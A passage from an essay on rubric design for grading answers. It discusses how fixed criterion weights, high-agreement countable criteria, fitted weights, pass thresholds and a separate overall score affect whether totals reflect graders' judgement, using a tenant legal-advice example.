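Anna and Ben might both think A is better, because bad legal advice could cost the tenant her deposit. An equally weighted rubric would still give B the higher total. Because the graders agree on every mark and on the overall verdict, their agreement statistics would be perfect and would not show that the total conflicts with their judgement.

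Graders can also agree on every part and still disagree overall. If Anna privately gives accuracy a weight of 50 per cent and Ben gives it 30, she prefers A and he prefers B. A fixed formula makes their totals agree because it sets the weights for them.

Asking graders for their weights may not solve this. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), a University of Nottingham study, estimated each criterion's weight from markers' holistic marks and found that these weights differed from the ones markers expected. If Anna says accuracy should count for half of the overall score, but her scores imply a third, someone has to decide which weight the rubric should use.

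### Countable criteria and what experts value

Graders agree most easily on criteria they can check by counting or looking something up. Nearly all of them can agree on how many legal sources an answer cites. Whether the answer gives sound advice matters more but is harder to agree on. Designers who drop every criterion with low agreement may therefore end up reliably measuring qualities that matter little.

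Suppose two experts' ratings of soundness correlate at only 0.6 because each expert adds independent errors to a shared view. Each expert's ratings then correlate with that view at √0.6, or about 0.77. If graders agree perfectly on the number of sources, but that number correlates with the shared view at only 0.4, one expert's ratings are still a much better guide to soundness than the count. Averaging three experts' ratings would raise the correlation from 0.77 to about 0.90, so adding graders can be a better response to disagreement than replacing the criterion.

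This argument fails if the experts disagree because they hold different values, since there is then no single shared view to approach. Specific criteria can also capture what matters. Schipolowski and Böhme concluded that their yes-or-no criteria and their broad scales measured the same underlying writing ability. They also describe an earlier study of younger German pupils in which the two methods' content scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 after the researchers allowed for measurement error. School essays may be an easy case, because educators have had a long time to work out what to look for. In JudgmentBench, the lawyers used rubrics that mostly checked completeness, and the total scores barely distinguished answers that differed in depth and judgement.

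One reply is to derive the criteria or their weights from experts' preferences, by collecting their overall verdicts and seeing which criteria predict them. In the example of Anna and Ben, a few dozen verdicts might show that both give accuracy more than 40 per cent of the weight. But a rubric fitted this way also inherits the experts' mistakes. If they tend to prefer longer answers, it will reward length or features that correlate with length.

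Designers can also stop good marks on one criterion from making up for failure on another. Jönsson and Balan note that when teachers average marks, pupils can pass without meeting all the requirements. A rule that no answer passes with less than 3 for accuracy would reject answer B, however friendly it is. But under that rule, a one-point disagreement about accuracy, between a 2 and a 3, decides the verdict.

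A simpler remedy is to add an overall item to the rubric, so graders can record what the other criteria leave out. If Anna and Ben both give A an overall 4 and B an overall 2.5, this item must carry more than a third of the total weight to put A ahead of B, with the other criteria weighted equally. But that much weight brings back much of the disagreement that separate criteria were supposed to reduce.

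Designers who keep the overall score separate don't have to choose a weight. If the grader whose rubric gave full marks to the harmful advice about rent had also scored that answer three out of ten overall, the designers would have known from the gap that the rubric was missing something.
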